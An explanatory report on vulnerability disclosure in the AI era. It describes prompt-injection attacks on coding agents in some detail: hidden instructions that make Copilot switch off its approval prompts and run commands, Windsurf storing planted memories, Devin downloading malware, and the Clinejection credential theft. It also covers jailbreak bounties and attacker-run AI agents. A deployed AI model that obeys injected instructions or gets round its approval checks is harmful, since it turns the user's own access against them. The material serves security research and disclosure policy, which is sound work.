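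The worms are better evidence that publishing exploits leads to attacks, because their writers copied published code, but a capable writer might have produced the same worm a few weeks later without it. Culp accepted that clever attackers would always be able to write worms, but complained that published exploits allowed "even relative novices" to do it too. On this view, the harm from publishing an exploit depends on how much skill it replaces, and AI models can now replace a lot of that skill without a published exploit.

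### Faster attacks on published vulnerabilities

When a vendor releases a patch, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. This once took a specialist, but AI models can now do much of the work. They can also read the vendor's notice and any proof of concept, then help write an exploit.

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group looked for signs of this in data up to August. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 18 different vulnerabilities a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Google divides these into zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them, and n-days, which are already public and have a patch. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, so n-days rose from about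 2.5 to 7. Most of the increase therefore came from vulnerabilities that were already public.

Google's researchers say only that AI may be responsible. They call it "possible" that attackers find it easier to have AI analyse patches, notices and proof-of-concept code than to look for new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly figures don't show which of these materials the attackers used. They are evidence about the effect of publication in general, but they can't separate the effect of a published exploit from that of the patch.

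Google's main example of speed has the same limitation. An AI agent from Hacktron AI found a vulnerability, CVE-2026-1731, in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days. Google chose this case because it was striking, so the four-day figure isn't comparable to the 16-day average that Arora and colleagues found.

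The number of published vulnerabilities grew at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts new CVE records by month, and its figures average about 4,000 a month in 2025 and 7,100 in the first eight months of 2026. That is about a 1.8-fold increase, compared with 1.7-fold for the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Both years had roughly one exploited vulnerability for every 400 new records. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different organisations and attackers have had less time to use the newest vulnerabilities. Still, there is no sign here that the average CVE record has become more likely to lead to an attack.

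If attackers can quickly build an exploit from a patch, withholding a proof of concept protects users for less time. Culp's compromise, in which researchers publish the remedy but not the attack, worked best when working out the attack from the remedy took rare skills. Vendors can't avoid the problem by withholding the patch too, because users need it. It therefore becomes more important how quickly users install the patch and how long researchers wait after its release to publish the details.

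### Finding vulnerabilities with AI

AI also helps people find vulnerabilities that nobody has published. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. The company gave trusted partners access so that they could repair their software, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. In June, 21 major vendors and open-source projects reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. Epoch AI calculated that this was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's announcement, but later revised that earlier figure from about 440 to about 490 (Epoch AI (2026)), which would make the June figure closer to three times as high.

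The increase continued after June. Across all organisations, high-severity and critical records rose from 2,035 in January to 7,995 in November. Epoch AI is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, but thinks greater interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed. Changes in reporting can also affect the count. For instance, the Linux kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024 and gave them to thousands of bug fixes.

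Epoch AI's count is useful for studying discovery, but it provides very little evidence about whether publishing exploits is wise, because a CVE record enters the count on the day it is published, whether or not anyone releases exploit code for it. The same is true of Google's finding that 50% of the vulnerabilities probably discovered by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of the difference in risk to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems instead of searching everything.

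Attackers can use agents in the same way. In September, Amazon found a server running Cairn, an open-source tool that coordinates AI agents for penetration testing. Its operator had left it open to the internet without a login, so Amazon could read the prompts and results. The operator, whom Amazon links to China with moderate confidence, had given the agents a list of university servers in East Asia and told them to "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a server. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a campaign of about 48 hours in which most attempts failed. The agents spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database without success. On another server they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked.

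They had more success with a server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that uses AI to label medical images. In about 11 minutes, the agents mapped the program's interface, found a file upload feature, and discovered a path traversal vulnerability that let them write files to the server. They then gained full control of the server. Amazon published its account on 20 November. Three days later CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it.

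No catalogue entry could have helped the agents find this vulnerability. IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026) reports that Amazon judged it a zero-day because it had no fix, notice or earlier mention in vulnerability databases. The case is therefore evidence about discovery, but it also bears on the publication of attack tools, because Cairn is a public attack tool with a legitimate purpose, like the password cracker Schneier discussed.

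The agents also tried and failed to exploit Log4Shell during the 16 hours they spent on the database, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*. Exploits for this well-known vulnerability had been public for nearly five years by then, but they only work on systems that run a vulnerable version of Log4j.

Faster discovery weakens the case for secrecy, because attackers are more likely to find a secret vulnerability on their own. In the earlier example, suppose that attackers' agents triple the attack rate under secrecy from 1 to 3 a week. Secrecy then leads to 3 × 40 = 120 attacks, while publication still leads to 30. But vendors are also receiving many more reports, and although public pressure can move one vulnerability to the front of the queue, it can't do that for thousands at once. If even a published vulnerability has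 to wait 30 weeks for a fix, publication leads to 5 × 30 = 150 attacks, and secrecy is better again.

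## What changes when the published attack works on deployed AI agents?

The comparison of secrecy and publication assumed that a vendor eventually releases a fix and that the fix stops the attacks. An attack on an AI agent may instead keep working indefinitely. It may also work on several companies' products, and its payload can be a few sentences that anyone could copy. But many agents run on their vendors' servers, where a vendor can change the product for every customer at once. These differences include reasons both for and against publishing an attack.

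### Partial fixes

Vendors can usually close the particular route a prompt injection took. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, could edit files in a project without asking, including its own settings file. Instructions hidden in source code could make Copilot turn off its requests for approval and then run the attacker's commands. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user's approval for changes to settings that affect security, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*.

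Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, concludes that the software around the model has to enforce security instead. The lack of a fix weakens the argument that publishing attacks speeds up fixes through public pressure, but strengthens the argument that users need to know about the risk. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected fixes for machine-learning flaws to be slow and imperfect, and advised people who disclose such flaws to inform users as well as vendors.

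Jailbreaks may be easier to repair, at least one at a time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, 2026) write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is less optimistic and says such fixes need long-term work across several disciplines.

A fix can also come too late for an agent that somebody has already attacked. Windsurf, another program for writing code, saved "memories" for later sessions without asking the user. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* shows how a hidden instruction could make the program save it as a memory and keep leaking data from later conversations. An update that closed the original route wouldn't necessarily delete the memory. Automatic cleanup is also difficult. Chen and colleagues explain that a malicious change to an agent's memory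 can look exactly like a legitimate one to the operating system, because the same agent writes to the same file with the same permissions.

### Attacks that work on several vendors' agents

Rehberger (2025) said in a conference talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, that the same prompt injection often works on different agents. In October 2024, he used a web page with a fake "support tool" to get an Anthropic agent to download and run malware. Ten months later, the same attack worked on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* (2025).

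Often only part of an attack transfers from one agent to another. Many models may follow the same malicious instructions, but the damage depends on which tools each product lets the model use without approval. For a demonstration virus called AgentHopper, Rehberger wrote one text with separate instructions for four coding agents, each exploiting a different weakness.

When the same attack works on several vendors' products, privately warning one vendor is less useful because the other vendors' customers stay exposed. Publishing the attack is also riskier because attackers learn something about several products at once. The finder could privately warn every affected vendor, but would first have to work out which products are affected, and everyone would then have to wait for the slowest vendor.

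### Payloads in plain language

Publishing an attack most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A payload in everyday English extends the zone to less skilled attackers, since people who could never write an exploit for Log4Shell can copy a sentence into an email.

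The zone may also shrink at the top, because attacks that are easy to write are easy to discover. At least two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, found the Copilot flaw independently of Rehberger. In August 2025, Rehberger described how the coding agent Cline could leak data through images. That same month, another team found that Cline could leak data through a different tool, according to Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025).

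Publishing a simple injection may therefore tell attackers little they couldn't have found in an afternoon, but publishing a chain like EchoLeak, which had to get past several defences in the right order, reveals much more. Both may be plainly worded, so the wording of an entry is a poor guide to how much it helps an attacker.

### Central updates that customers can't see

In April 2025 the security company Tenable told Google about a flaw that could leak personal details saved in Gemini, Google's assistant. Google went back to an earlier version of the model (Tenable's *TRA-2025-23* (2025)). A central fix like this can protect everyone at once, with no update for customers to install and no patch for attackers to study, which is a reason to tell the vendor first.

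However, customers can't check the fix. Noma Labs reported a flaw in Gemini Enterprise in June 2025 and worked with Google until November to resolve it, but SC Media reports that Google hasn't disclosed the technical details of the fix. Amazon fixed a flaw in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, in July 2025 and issued a notice without a CVE number in October.

A new version number may not tell users whether a reported flaw has been fixed. The security company VerSprite reported a prompt injection in CodeGPT, an add-on for programmers, and received no reply. When a new version came out six days later, VerSprite had to run the attack again to find out whether the developers had quietly fixed the flaw. They hadn't, according to VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak*. A customer without the attack couldn't have run this test, which is a good reason for somebody independent to have a working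 copy, though not necessarily for everybody to have one.

### The harm condition with slow and fast fixes

The earlier example had 1 attack a week under secrecy and 5 after publication. Changing only the time to a fix can reverse the result:

| Invented situation | Attacks with publication | Attacks with secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity brings a fix in 6 weeks | 5 × 6 = 30 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| The fix takes 30 weeks despite the publicity | 5 × 30 = 150 | 40 |
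| Publicity brings a central update in 1 week | 5 × 1 = 5 | 40 |
| The attack works on four products, of which one gets a fix in 1 week and three in 20 weeks | 5 + 3 × (5 × 20) = 305 | 4 × 40 = 160 |

At these attack rates, publication is better for a single product only if it leads to a fix within 8 weeks. A fast central update easily meets that limit. But if the vendor would have updated just as fast after a private report, keeping the attack secret until the update would have led to only 1 attack. Publication therefore helps when the vendor can act quickly but won't without pressure.

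If no fix is ever coming, users are exposed for the same number of weeks with or without publication, so publication means five times as many attacks unless users protect themselves. Suppose a share *p* of users respond to the news by switching off the risky feature, and attacks fall in proportion. The attack rate is then 5 × (1 − *p*) times what it would be without publication, which is below 1 only if more than 80% of users act. That is a high share, given how few people installed the patches that would have stopped the worms of 2001. If publication only doubles the attack rate, slightly more than half of users would be enough.

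### The case for publishing

In *Why I attack*, Nicholas Carlini (2024), who has spent much of his career breaking defences for machine-learning systems, favours giving developers time before publishing an attack if they can fix the flaw. If they can't, he favours publishing at once, because waiting only lets more people come to rely on a broken system.

Carlini's main example is Glaze, a tool that adds faint noise to artists' pictures to stop AI companies from training on them. An artist can't update a picture that somebody has already downloaded, so a later version of Glaze can't protect it. Each day the attack stayed secret, more artists might have posted pictures under a false sense of security. By the same reasoning, he gave OpenAI 90 days to repair a flaw that made ChatGPT reveal training data, because OpenAI could change how the service worked.

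Carlini has also kept a flaw secret for years. As a student, he found a way to change other students' enrolment at his university, and he said nothing publicly while he was there. The flaw was easy to patch, but the people who had built the system had left. Students also had to use the system, so a public warning would have helped only attackers.

Agents fall between these examples because the vendor can block one route of attack, as with ChatGPT, but the general weakness remains, as with Glaze. Carlini faced a similar situation when he found that many popular Chrome extensions shared a type of vulnerability. He reported the individual bugs, waited for fixes, and then published the general problem so that other developers could avoid it.

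Rehberger argues for publishing attacks because users can't decide sensibly how much access to their files and accounts to give an agent if they don't know what a stranger's text can make it do. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he also hopes that publication will help readers see through marketing for systems that nobody yet knows how to build securely. According to its website, the project also exposes unresponsive vendors to encourage them to act (Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025)).

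CSET went further and recommended that disclosures of machine-learning flaws give priority to proofs of concept. One of its reasons was that such exploits were brittle and often failed, which made them more a useful warning than a real threat. That was fair for many laboratory attacks on image classifiers, but it is less true of attacks on deployed agents. Rehberger found that his attacks often worked on the first try once an agent had reached a web page he controlled.

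### The case for restraint

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during a debate over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Both sides borrowed ideas from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Some researchers who published similar models replied that secrecy didn't work and that defenders needed access.

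Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison with software vulnerabilities worked. Publishing a software vulnerability often helps defenders because a patch typically takes a few weeks to write, removes the problem completely and is easy to distribute. AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are much harder to change. For example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and the fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit that can't be patched. Detectors are of limited help because attackers can test their output against a detector until something gets through.

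They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, and they studied research that people could misuse, such as text generators, rather than attacks on agents. Their conclusion therefore doesn't transfer directly, but two of their questions still apply, namely whether the weakness is fundamental or superficial and how hard it is to distribute a solution. Prompt injection in a hosted agent is a fundamental weakness, which favours restraint in publishing, but the vendor can distribute any partial fix immediately.

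Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon publish the same attack. Everyone could use that excuse, so they think a researcher should ask what rule the whole field should follow. Carlini relies partly on rediscovery to defend an attack that copied part of a ChatGPT model, and another team did publish the same attack a week later. But he worried mainly that someone else would find the attack and keep it for private gain. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that concern, since they count attackers' own discoveries as something that makes publication less harmful.

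The case for restraint is strongest for jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want more openness from AI companies, but they say it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before it is fixed, because people could use it to collect dangerous information. The argument that publication lets users protect themselves also fails here. A company that learns of a prompt injection can disconnect its agent from its email, but learning of a jailbreak gives the potential victims of a weapon no similar way to protect themselves.

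### Twenty-nine posts in August 2025

Rehberger spent months testing coding agents before he began publishing his results almost daily in August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which name 15 products, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. He found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to the vendors before publishing. Some vendors fixed them within days, while others ignored him for months.

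Six of the products show how much the outcomes differed:

| Product | Report to vendor | Vendor's response | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May | Fix on 6 June | Fixed |
| GitHub Copilot | 29 June | Fix on 12 August | Fixed the same day |
| Amazon Q Developer (running commands) | 5 July | Fix on 17 July | Fixed |
| Devin | 6 April | Acknowledgement, then silence | No fix known |
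| Google Jules (remote control) | 1 June | Report closed on 13 June as a known issue | No fix known |
| Windsurf | 30 May | Acknowledgement, then silence | Unfixed |

The Claude Code flaw was a small gap in its permission rules. Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, but not those on a list of commands treated as safe. Some of these looked up internet addresses, and an attacker could get the agent to hide a secret in the address it looked up. The same method worked on Amazon Q.

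Instructions on a web page could make Devin, an AI agent from Cognition, download a program that gave the attacker control of the computer Devin worked on. Rehberger asked repeatedly about a fix and had no answer after more than 120 days. He then published the attack so that users could protect themselves, and advised them to keep sensitive data away from Devin (Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*). He published less detail about Windsurf, whose vendor had also stopped answering. He described the method and its effects but withheld the payloads and some technical details.

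Windsurf contacted him soon after his first post about its product and promised fixes, without giving a date. This supports the argument that publicity gets vendors' attention, but the effect was narrow. The security company HiddenLayer had reported another Windsurf flaw on 1 August and followed up on 14 August. According to the timeline in its *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), it had received no response by 18 September, and it published in October.

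Willison looked at the first 15 posts and thought that most of the unfixed flaws could not be fixed without making the product much less useful. If he is right, more pressure on those vendors might get customers a clearer warning, but would be less likely to get them a fix. Devin, for example, is useful partly because it can browse the web and run programs unsupervised, and the attack used those abilities.

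Only some other developers learned from the posts. Several posts described instructions written in invisible characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. Amp and Amazon Q added protection against them, while many other agents remained vulnerable, according to Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. In December Rehberger said Google still hadn't dealt with the problem in its models, 22 months after the first report. He also found data leaks in Antigravity, a newer Google program for writing code. One used a web-reading tool with the same name as the tool he had exploited in Windsurf (Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*).

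He ended the series with AgentHopper, which could spread from one programmer's agent to another's through shared code. All four vendors had patched the weaknesses it used before he described it, and he had designed it to require his approval before infecting anything. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* mentions several recent real attacks in which criminals exploited coding agents, but it doesn't connect them to anything he had published.

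### Have attackers reused a published agent attack?

The closest documented case involves Cline. In December 2025 its developers set up an AI agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone with an account could file a report, and the agent could run commands. Writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes how a malicious report could start a chain of steps that ended with the theft of the credentials for releasing new versions of Cline. The order of events matters:

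- **1 January 2026:** Khan reported the flaw privately. Three more attempts to reach the company got him only a ticket number.
- **31 January to 3 February:** Cline's nightly release process failed in an unusual way, which suggested that somebody had tampered with it.
- **9 February:** Khan published the attack. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials.
- **10 February:** An anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold credentials that still worked.
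- **17 February:** Somebody used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw on users' machines and was available for about eight hours. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) states that it contained no malicious code. Cline had meant to cancel the credential on 9 February but deleted the wrong one.

The tampering happened before Khan's article came out, so the article can't have caused it, but an earlier publication may have contributed. The failures resembled the traces left by an open-source tool that Khan had released to demonstrate this kind of tampering, and he thinks the intruder may have used it. The security company Aikido had also publicly described the insecure set-up that Cline's agent used. CyberScoop reports that Aikido sent Google a proof of concept for a related flaw, which Google fixed. But nobody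 has proved that the intruder entered through the AI agent, and Khan couldn't tell whether the intruder was a criminal or another researcher.

The release on 17 February came after Khan's article, and the publicity may have prompted somebody to use a credential before it stopped working, though the same person might have used it anyway. Publication also had a clear benefit, because Cline had ignored a private report for 39 days but acted within a day of the article. Cline replaced the credentials for its main extension, which had passed 5 million installs, before anyone released a malicious version of it.

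Evidence on jailbreaks is equally incomplete. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a terrorist group, trains its members in jailbreaking, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but they don't trace the methods to any publication. They also describe research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. These jailbreaks worked across many harmful requests. Published techniques can therefore remain useful to attackers, though it is unclear how often attackers get them from researchers.

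None of these cases shows that publishing an attack on an AI agent caused a later attack. One explanation is that publication rarely leads to attacks. Pustozerova and colleagues note that attackers still overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks tailored to a particular model. But plain-language injections are also cheap, so that preference may not protect agents for long.

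Another explanation is that nobody would notice a copied attack. CISA recorded no exploitation of the Copilot flaw in its CVE entry (MITRE, *CVE-2025-53773*, 2025), but it made that assessment on 13 August 2025, one day after publication. Culp could trace the worms of 2001 by their copied code, but an attacker can reword a prompt injection in seconds, and the hijacked agent then acts through its user's own account. In the Cline case, the clue came from a conventional piece of software, not from the text that might have hijacked the agent. Researchers could put an unusual but harmless phrase in each published example for vendors to look for in their logs, but this would catch only attackers who copied the text without changing it.

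## How do people who find AI flaws report and disclose them?

Khan reported a flaw to Cline privately and heard nothing useful for 39 days. Rehberger spent more than 120 days asking about a fix for Devin. Both were following coordinated disclosure, a process that software companies and researchers largely agree on. Many AI companies follow it for ordinary bugs but turn away reports of jailbreaks, or pay for them only if the finder promises to keep them secret.

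### From private report to public notice

In July 2026 five cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Japan and the Netherlands described the process in CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They wrote for software makers and online services and didn't discuss jailbreaks, but the steps also suit an AI agent. Suppose a researcher discovers that the calendar attack works on a company's agent:

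1. The researcher finds the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which explains what outsiders may test and where to send reports. The researcher then sends a summary and a proof of concept.
2. The company replies within two or three business days. Its staff carry out triage, which means confirming that the attack works and deciding how urgent it is.
3. The company and the researcher agree on an embargo, during which both keep the flaw secret.
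4. Developers write a fix and let the researcher test it. They also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the product.
5. The company assigns a CVE number, or asks another numbering authority to do so.
6. The company publishes a notice that anyone can read without logging in. It lists the affected versions, the severity, the remedy and any known attacks, and credits the researcher if the researcher agrees.

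Some companies skip the last step and fix the flaw without announcing it. The agencies advise against this, partly because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know why they need it. That reason is weaker for a hosted agent, but customers still need a notice to find out whether somebody could have taken their calendar data before the fix.

Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing another company's system can break anti-hacking laws. The agencies recommend a safe harbour, in which the company promises to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. In return, researchers should use the attack only as far as needed to confirm the flaw. For the calendar attack, that would mean using their own account and invented appointments.

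A safe harbour doesn't bind everyone, though. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) welcomed the guidance but pointed out that it leaves the statutes unchanged, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. The guidance is also voluntary and sets no penalty for AI companies that ignore it.

### Deadlines and coordinators

The agencies don't recommend a particular embargo length. Ninety days is the best-known default, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, adopted it. A deadline is especially useful for flaws in AI systems, because a researcher who waits for a complete fix to prompt injection may never be able to publish.

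A longer embargo gives developers more time to fix a flaw, but it also gives attackers more time to find it themselves. An embargo that covers more companies is also more likely to leak. For example, if each company had a hypothetical 2% chance of leaking a report, independent of the others, the chance of at least one leak among eight companies would be about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸).

When a flaw affects several companies, or a company doesn't answer, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The oldest is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which also collected reports in the days of Bugtraq. Its staff find the right contacts, pass on the report, and try to get everyone to publish at the same time. CERT/CC can't force a company to fix anything, but it can publish without the company's consent. Its usual deadline is 45 days, half of Project Zero's.

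CISA also coordinates disclosures. Its analysts check whether a reported vulnerability is real and compare it with earlier reports to catch duplicates, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.

Triage has become harder now that AI finds so many vulnerabilities. *Policy Pulse* reports that, by Anthropic's count, one of the company's programmes had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. In its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, Anthropic now promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. This limit does not apply to vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

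### What 264 AI vendors accept

Many AI companies do not follow the agencies' first recommendation, which is to publish a way to report vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, studied 264 companies that the market analyst Gartner lists as suppliers of AI products. They searched the companies' websites, bug bounty platforms and the wider web, and for 96 companies (36%) they found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security problems. Two of the 96 may have closed down.

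The share without a channel was much smaller among companies that provide AI models, at 8%, but it was 68% among suppliers of data science and machine-learning platforms. Outsiders often have less access to those platforms than to a public chatbot, so a missing channel there may matter less.

Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI-related flaws in their policies. Companies that don't mention these flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy but had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. When a policy doesn't mention AI flaws, a researcher has to guess whether the company wants the report.

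Piao and colleagues counted which kinds of flaw the vendors explicitly accepted or excluded:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

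Of the 264 companies in this study, 48 mentioned AI, but only 14 stated a position on prompt injections and 11 on jailbreaks. The acceptance rates of 71% for prompt injections and 27% for jailbreaks are shares of those small groups. If two more vendors had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the 27% would have been 45%. About 4% of all 264 companies explicitly accepted prompt injections, and 1% accepted jailbreaks. The study also ends in August 2025, before some of the programmes that AI companies now run.

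How a researcher describes a flaw may affect whether a vendor accepts the report. A vendor that excludes "prompt injection" might still accept a report that a stranger can read a customer's calendar, since all nine vendors that took a position on unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Some of the companies that excluded AI flaws made exceptions if the finder could demonstrate real harm.

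Policies that mentioned AI were closer to the agencies' advice in other ways. About two-thirds offered a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. Large companies such as Microsoft and Google already had experienced security teams, and those teams were also more likely to have thought about AI, so mentioning AI probably didn't cause these differences.

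Vendors generally paid at least as much for AI flaws as for ordinary vulnerabilities of equal severity. Of the 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same, 9 paid more, and 4 paid less.

### Why companies turn away jailbreaks

Vendors most often excluded AI flaws because they saw no measurable effect on security or considered the model's behaviour normal. Some said the flaws were hard to reproduce. According to Piao and colleagues, Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete fix might be infeasible. OpenAI similarly argued that problems with a model are not separate bugs that it can fix directly.

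Google's first reason makes sense if someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, because nobody else sees the reply. It is much weaker if the reply explains how to make a weapon, since the possible victims are outside the session. The second reason applies to prompt injection too, and most vendors that took a position on prompt injection accepted it.

The number of reports is a more practical concern. Attendees at DEF CON produced simple jailbreaks so quickly that the judges stopped paying for them after a day. A company that invited every jailbreak could miss the dangerous ones among thousands of trivial reports. It could avoid this by limiting its programme to universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, while still providing another way to report the rest.

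Google tells users to report bad responses through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for illegal content. Neither let them explain how they got the response, and Google didn't promise to act on reports. These tools may help Google count bad responses, but they can't replace a disclosure programme for a jailbreak that works on hundreds of questions.

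SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, provides an email address for reporting safety problems. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports out of fear of lawsuits, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone prove negligence. That is possible, but the lack of a further reply could also mean that nobody was checking the inbox.

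### Secrecy agreements and self-graded severity

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make weapons. Researchers have to apply, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, response, finding and communication.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these NDAs have no end date. Coordinated disclosure normally limits secrecy to a few months, but these agreements let a company keep a flaw secret indefinitely, whether or not it has fixed it. They also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn other companies whose models have the same flaw. Governments and the public can't find out how often safeguards fail or how long repairs take.

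The five agencies similarly advise software suppliers not to use blanket NDAs and to check that any bounty platform they hire doesn't impose them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would still keep full prompts and harmful responses confidential, but would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They would also let researchers tell governments and other affected companies before then.

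This compromise would work better for some jailbreaks than for others. A jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, and even a general description might help someone find a variant. A company could reasonably want more than a few months of silence about a jailbreak that reveals how to make a biological weapon. But a longer embargo could still have a review date, rather than ending only when the company chooses.

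The company that built a safeguard also decides how serious a jailbreak is, often using an unpublished scoring guide. A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to give low scores. Finders have the opposite incentive, because a higher score can mean a bigger reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their scoring guides and let an independent expert hear appeals. Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale could provide a common guide, but only for cybersecurity.

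If researchers dislike the terms, they may go elsewhere. Anthropic has acknowledged that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others might post it publicly for attention or to force a fix. On the technology forum Hacker News, several people criticised the NDA for OpenAI's biological bounty, and one said it was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable researchers have stayed away because of the terms.

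Barton-Cooper and Gleave have both found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for OpenAI and other developers. So they have direct experience of how companies respond, but they see less of the reports that companies have to reject.

### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic's terms depend on the type of jailbreak. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats. Its newer programme covers jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced the cyber programme along with its draft severity scale, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave described its terms in August 2026:

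| | Biological jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| NDA | Required | Not required |
| Reward | Up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | None |
| Publishing the jailbreak | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Allowed after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected companies | Unclear | Allowed |

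Participants in the biological programme get free access to a test version of the model and a set of harmful questions. A successful jailbreak has to work across many of the questions and produce detailed answers. Anthropic grades the answers with an internal scoring guide and decides at its sole discretion whether to pay. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but not who else takes part or what the questions are.

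Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the cyber programme's openness to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle such reports. But Anthropic already had similar terms for ordinary security bugs. In a policy dated May 2026, the month before the Fable 5 incident, it supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and promised never to stop them from reporting similar ones to other companies. The customs of software security may therefore explain the programme's openness as much as government pressure does.

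The danger also differs because a software maker may be able to fix a vulnerability that a jailbroken model finds, but nobody can patch people's susceptibility to a disease. This supports tighter control of biological jailbreaks, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should control publication indefinitely.

Under Anthropic's May policy, researchers could not reveal a vulnerability until the company confirmed in writing that they could. The policy itself set no maximum wait, but referred researchers to the disclosure guidelines of HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme. It also excluded jailbreaks from rewards, but gave an email address for reporting them.

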